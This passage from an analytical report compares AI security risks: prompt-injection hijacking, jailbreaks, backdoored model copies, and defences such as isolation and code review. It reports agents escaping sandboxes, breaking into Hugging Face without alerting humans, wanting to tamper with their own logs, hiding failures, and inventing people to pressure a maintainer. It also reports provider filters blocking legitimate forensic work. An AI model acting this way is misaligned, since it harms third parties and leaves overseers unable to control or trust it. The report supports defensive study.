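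A newer Chinese model did much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), testers hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The second test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

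CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models as downloaded, without filters. That is a reasonable way to compare what customers receive, but some of the American advantage may come from the filters, and a company running GLM-5.2 could add its own.

American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were much harder to hijack than others, but the more capable ones were not consistently harder.

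### Jailbreaks and misuse

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person using the model, and the victim is usually someone else. DeepSeek's R1 complied with almost every malicious request in NIST's jailbreak test. GLM-5.2 again did better, refusing most of CAISI's malicious questions about hacking, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI stated no malicious purpose, though they involved building working attacks.

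Some open-weight models from outside China also have weak safeguards. Cisco tried multi-message jailbreaks on open-weight models from seven companies, and ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* reports success rates from 26 percent for a small Google model to 93 percent for one from the French company Mistral. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals. CBS News reports that a Hugging Face search for "abliterated", the usual name for such models, returns more than 8,000 results.

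Criminals already use Chinese models. Several of South Korea's largest banks suffered break-ins in late September and early October 2026, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Fedasiuk mentions malware, identified by Google, that uses Qwen to write code during a break-in.

There is much more evidence of misuse than of planted triggers. The two risks compete for lawmakers' attention, but misuse has little bearing on which model a company should choose. A bank in Seoul that bans DeepSeek from its own computers is just as exposed to criminals who use it.

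### Altered copies

Katie Paxton-Fear's quick and cheap experiment of July 2026 shows what a stranger can do to a model after its release. She first tested whether retraining could make a model switch JavaScript coding conventions against explicit instructions. When that worked, she moved on to a backdoor. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones, according to Digital Trends.

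There were earlier demonstrations. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) introduced BadSeek, an altered version of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights. It behaved almost exactly like the original but added a malicious script to web pages. A second version, which sorted emails, classified any message from the developer's own domain as safe. The training took half an hour on one graphics processor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes altered models that inserted a malicious payload every time someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, but otherwise worked normally.

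An attacker still has to persuade people to download the altered copy. According to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than one in 2,500. Protect AI flagged suspicious files in far more models, 51,700. JFrog was counting ordinary malware, not triggers hidden in weights.

Companies can easily guard against altered copies by downloading the weights from the developer's own page and checking the file's fingerprint. But many people want a version that someone has compressed to run on a smaller machine, and its fingerprint never matches the original's. A careful company can compress the weights itself. Neither precaution helps if the developer planted the trigger.

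### Agents that nobody told to attack

The most serious public incident of 2026 involved American models that nobody had sabotaged. In July, OpenAI tested how well about 1,200 agents could exploit a collection of real software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* recounts that agents escaped their sealed test environments, left notes for one another, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, and that none of them alerted a human.

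Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and tried to investigate it with leading American models. The providers' filters couldn't distinguish the forensic work from an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but argues that a ban on them would have left an American company less able to defend itself.

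Sherman's example is good evidence for keeping a model that no provider can block, but weaker evidence for keeping a Chinese one, since an American open-weight model would have had no provider's filter either. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did have a practical advantage in quality, since it was probably the best open-weight model available when it came out in June.

British tests found similar behaviour on a smaller scale. The UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models through a hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that were clearly out of bounds. *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about normal use.

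Agents running on Chinese models also break rules. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Reuters counted at least 20 studies in September 2026 of such agents' deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any such agent had independently escaped its operator's control, as agents at American companies had. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment but didn't attack anyone outside.

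The shorter list of Chinese incidents may partly reflect secrecy. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Chinese labs' technical papers describe agents misusing network access they already had and sometimes crashing internal systems, but none reports an incident on someone else's network. American law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents.

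The table compares these risks with a trigger planted by the developer.

| Risk | What people have observed | Who can cause it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Frequent success in tests, against models from every country tested | Anyone who can put text in front of the agent | Filters, few permissions, human approval of risky actions |
| Misuse | Real break-ins | Anyone with the weights or a working jailbreak | The victim's own security |
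| Altered copies | Malware in some uploaded files; hidden triggers in demonstrations | Anyone who can upload a model | Official downloads and file fingerprints |
| Unplanned actions | Real break-ins by American agents; rule-breaking by Chinese ones in tests | Nobody has to intend it | Isolation and live monitoring |
| Planted trigger | No public case in a major Chinese release | The developer, an employee, or someone who poisons the training data | Isolation for some payloads, code review for others |

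### Do ordinary defences work against a planted trigger?

Some precautions help against several of these risks, including planted triggers. Suppose Corvane runs its coding agent on a machine with no outbound internet connection. The agent can open only the project it is working on, and its password expires at the end of the day. A separate computer records every command, and a programmer reads the code before it goes live.

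A payload that tries to send files to another country would fail on that machine, whatever set it off. Cohere's sealed test environment contained the Qwen upload attempt in this way, although nobody knew the cause. A payload that deletes files could damage one project, which Corvane could restore from a backup. Neither protection requires the company to find a trigger or suspect one exists.

These precautions take some care because programmers often want an agent to download software packages, and every address it is allowed to reach is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents also showed that an agent may escape a badly built enclosure. ChinaTalk reports that at least a fifth of those agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, which is a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't edit them.

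Blocking network access doesn't stop insecure code, so here Corvane depends on code review. Unsafe database lookups are among the best-known programming mistakes, and automated checking tools look for them. A firm that used such a tool would have a good chance of catching the Corvane payload. It would probably attribute the flaw to carelessness, but fixing it would still protect the customer table.

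A competent saboteur would therefore choose a subtler flaw. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* suggests a one-character typo in the name of a software package, which could make the program fetch an attacker's package instead of the real one. The code might also do damage on the programmer's machine before anyone reviews it.

Human reviewers have a mixed record. In the most serious of the British incidents, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who spotted the code and refused it. But in 2003, someone added two lines to a copy of the Linux kernel that looked like a routine error check. A single equals sign in place of a double one would have let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Developers caught the change before it reached a release, but only because it had no matching entry in their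 main records.

Slanted advice is even harder to contain. BadSeek's email filter did harm by giving a wrong answer, without running a command or contacting a server. If Corvane asked a model to rank bids from port operators and the model slightly favoured one of them, the answer would look ordinary in a log. Corvane could compare the rankings with those of an unrelated model, or have its staff rank some bids without seeing the model's answer. Either check would probably reveal a strong bias, but a small one might look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

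### Who runs the server, and what should the rules require?

Semafor relayed Samm Sacks's argument that who operates the server matters more than who made the model. That doesn't hold for hijacking and jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's servers, and the weaknesses were still there. But the server's operator does decide whether the agent can reach the internet and who reads the logs, and in that wider sense her argument also applies to a planted trigger.

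Fedasiuk would write something like Sacks's view into law. He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission require AI services to disclose where they process and store users' data. He would also bar contractors that handle sensitive government information from using models that process data on servers within reach of a foreign adversary. Neither rule would affect a Qwen model running on servers in Virginia.

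His other proposals deal with the models themselves. He wants the Commerce Department to require sites such as Hugging Face to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. That should help against altered copies, but the scan would miss a new kind of trigger. He also wants American cloud companies to host only models that reach minimum scores on safety tests such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks. In April 2026 he expected this to exclude many Chinese models. GLM-5.2's results three months later suggest that a Chinese lab could improve its scores if it tried. A model with the Corvane backdoor could also get a perfect score on these tests.

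Fedasiuk recognises these gaps, so he also wants Congress to settle who is liable when a poisoned model does harm. Liability would give American hosting sites a reason to check what they distribute. It would affect a developer in Hangzhou much less, and Fedasiuk expects the most capable attackers to move to sites outside American jurisdiction.

A writer in Just Security is more confident about testing, and proposes a common standard for models from any country that would cover jailbreaks, hijacking and backdoors. The writer calls all three measurable, which is true of jailbreaks and hijacking but goes well beyond what scanners have achieved for backdoors. A certificate that claimed to cover all three could give buyers more confidence than the tests justify.

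### Why a rarer harm can matter more

Hijacking could be far more common than sabotage by a developer without doing more harm overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies use the same model and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing $1 million to a hijacker. In a typical year, about 20 companies would be hit, for a total loss of about $20 million, and it would be extremely unlikely for more than 40 to be hit.

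Now suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance per year that someone uses a planted trigger against all 1,000 companies at once. If each company again loses $1 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year, a quarter of the loss from hijacking. But companies that fail together can't borrow each other's capacity, and there aren't enough specialists to repair them all. If that raises the loss to $10 million each, the expected loss becomes $50 million a year. Governments and insurers would also care that the companies would lose $10 billion all at once.

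Something similar happened in June 2017, when attackers tampered with updates to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. The malware, called NotPetya, spread far beyond the country. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and the White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence.

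The comparison with NotPetya fits only planted triggers that can reach many companies at once. A backdoor aimed only at Corvane could ruin Corvane, but it couldn't disable a thousand companies. A trigger with that reach could be a date or a major news event, which are among the easier triggers to test for, or a secret phrase spread across many websites.

Hijacking can also affect many companies at once. In the competition that CAISI helped analyse, some families of attack worked across different models and tasks. An attacker who finds one that works on Qwen can send it to every company using Qwen, and Alibaba can't repair the copies those companies have already downloaded. The 2 percent chances in the example would then no longer be independent, and hijacking, like a planted trigger, could produce a catastrophic year.
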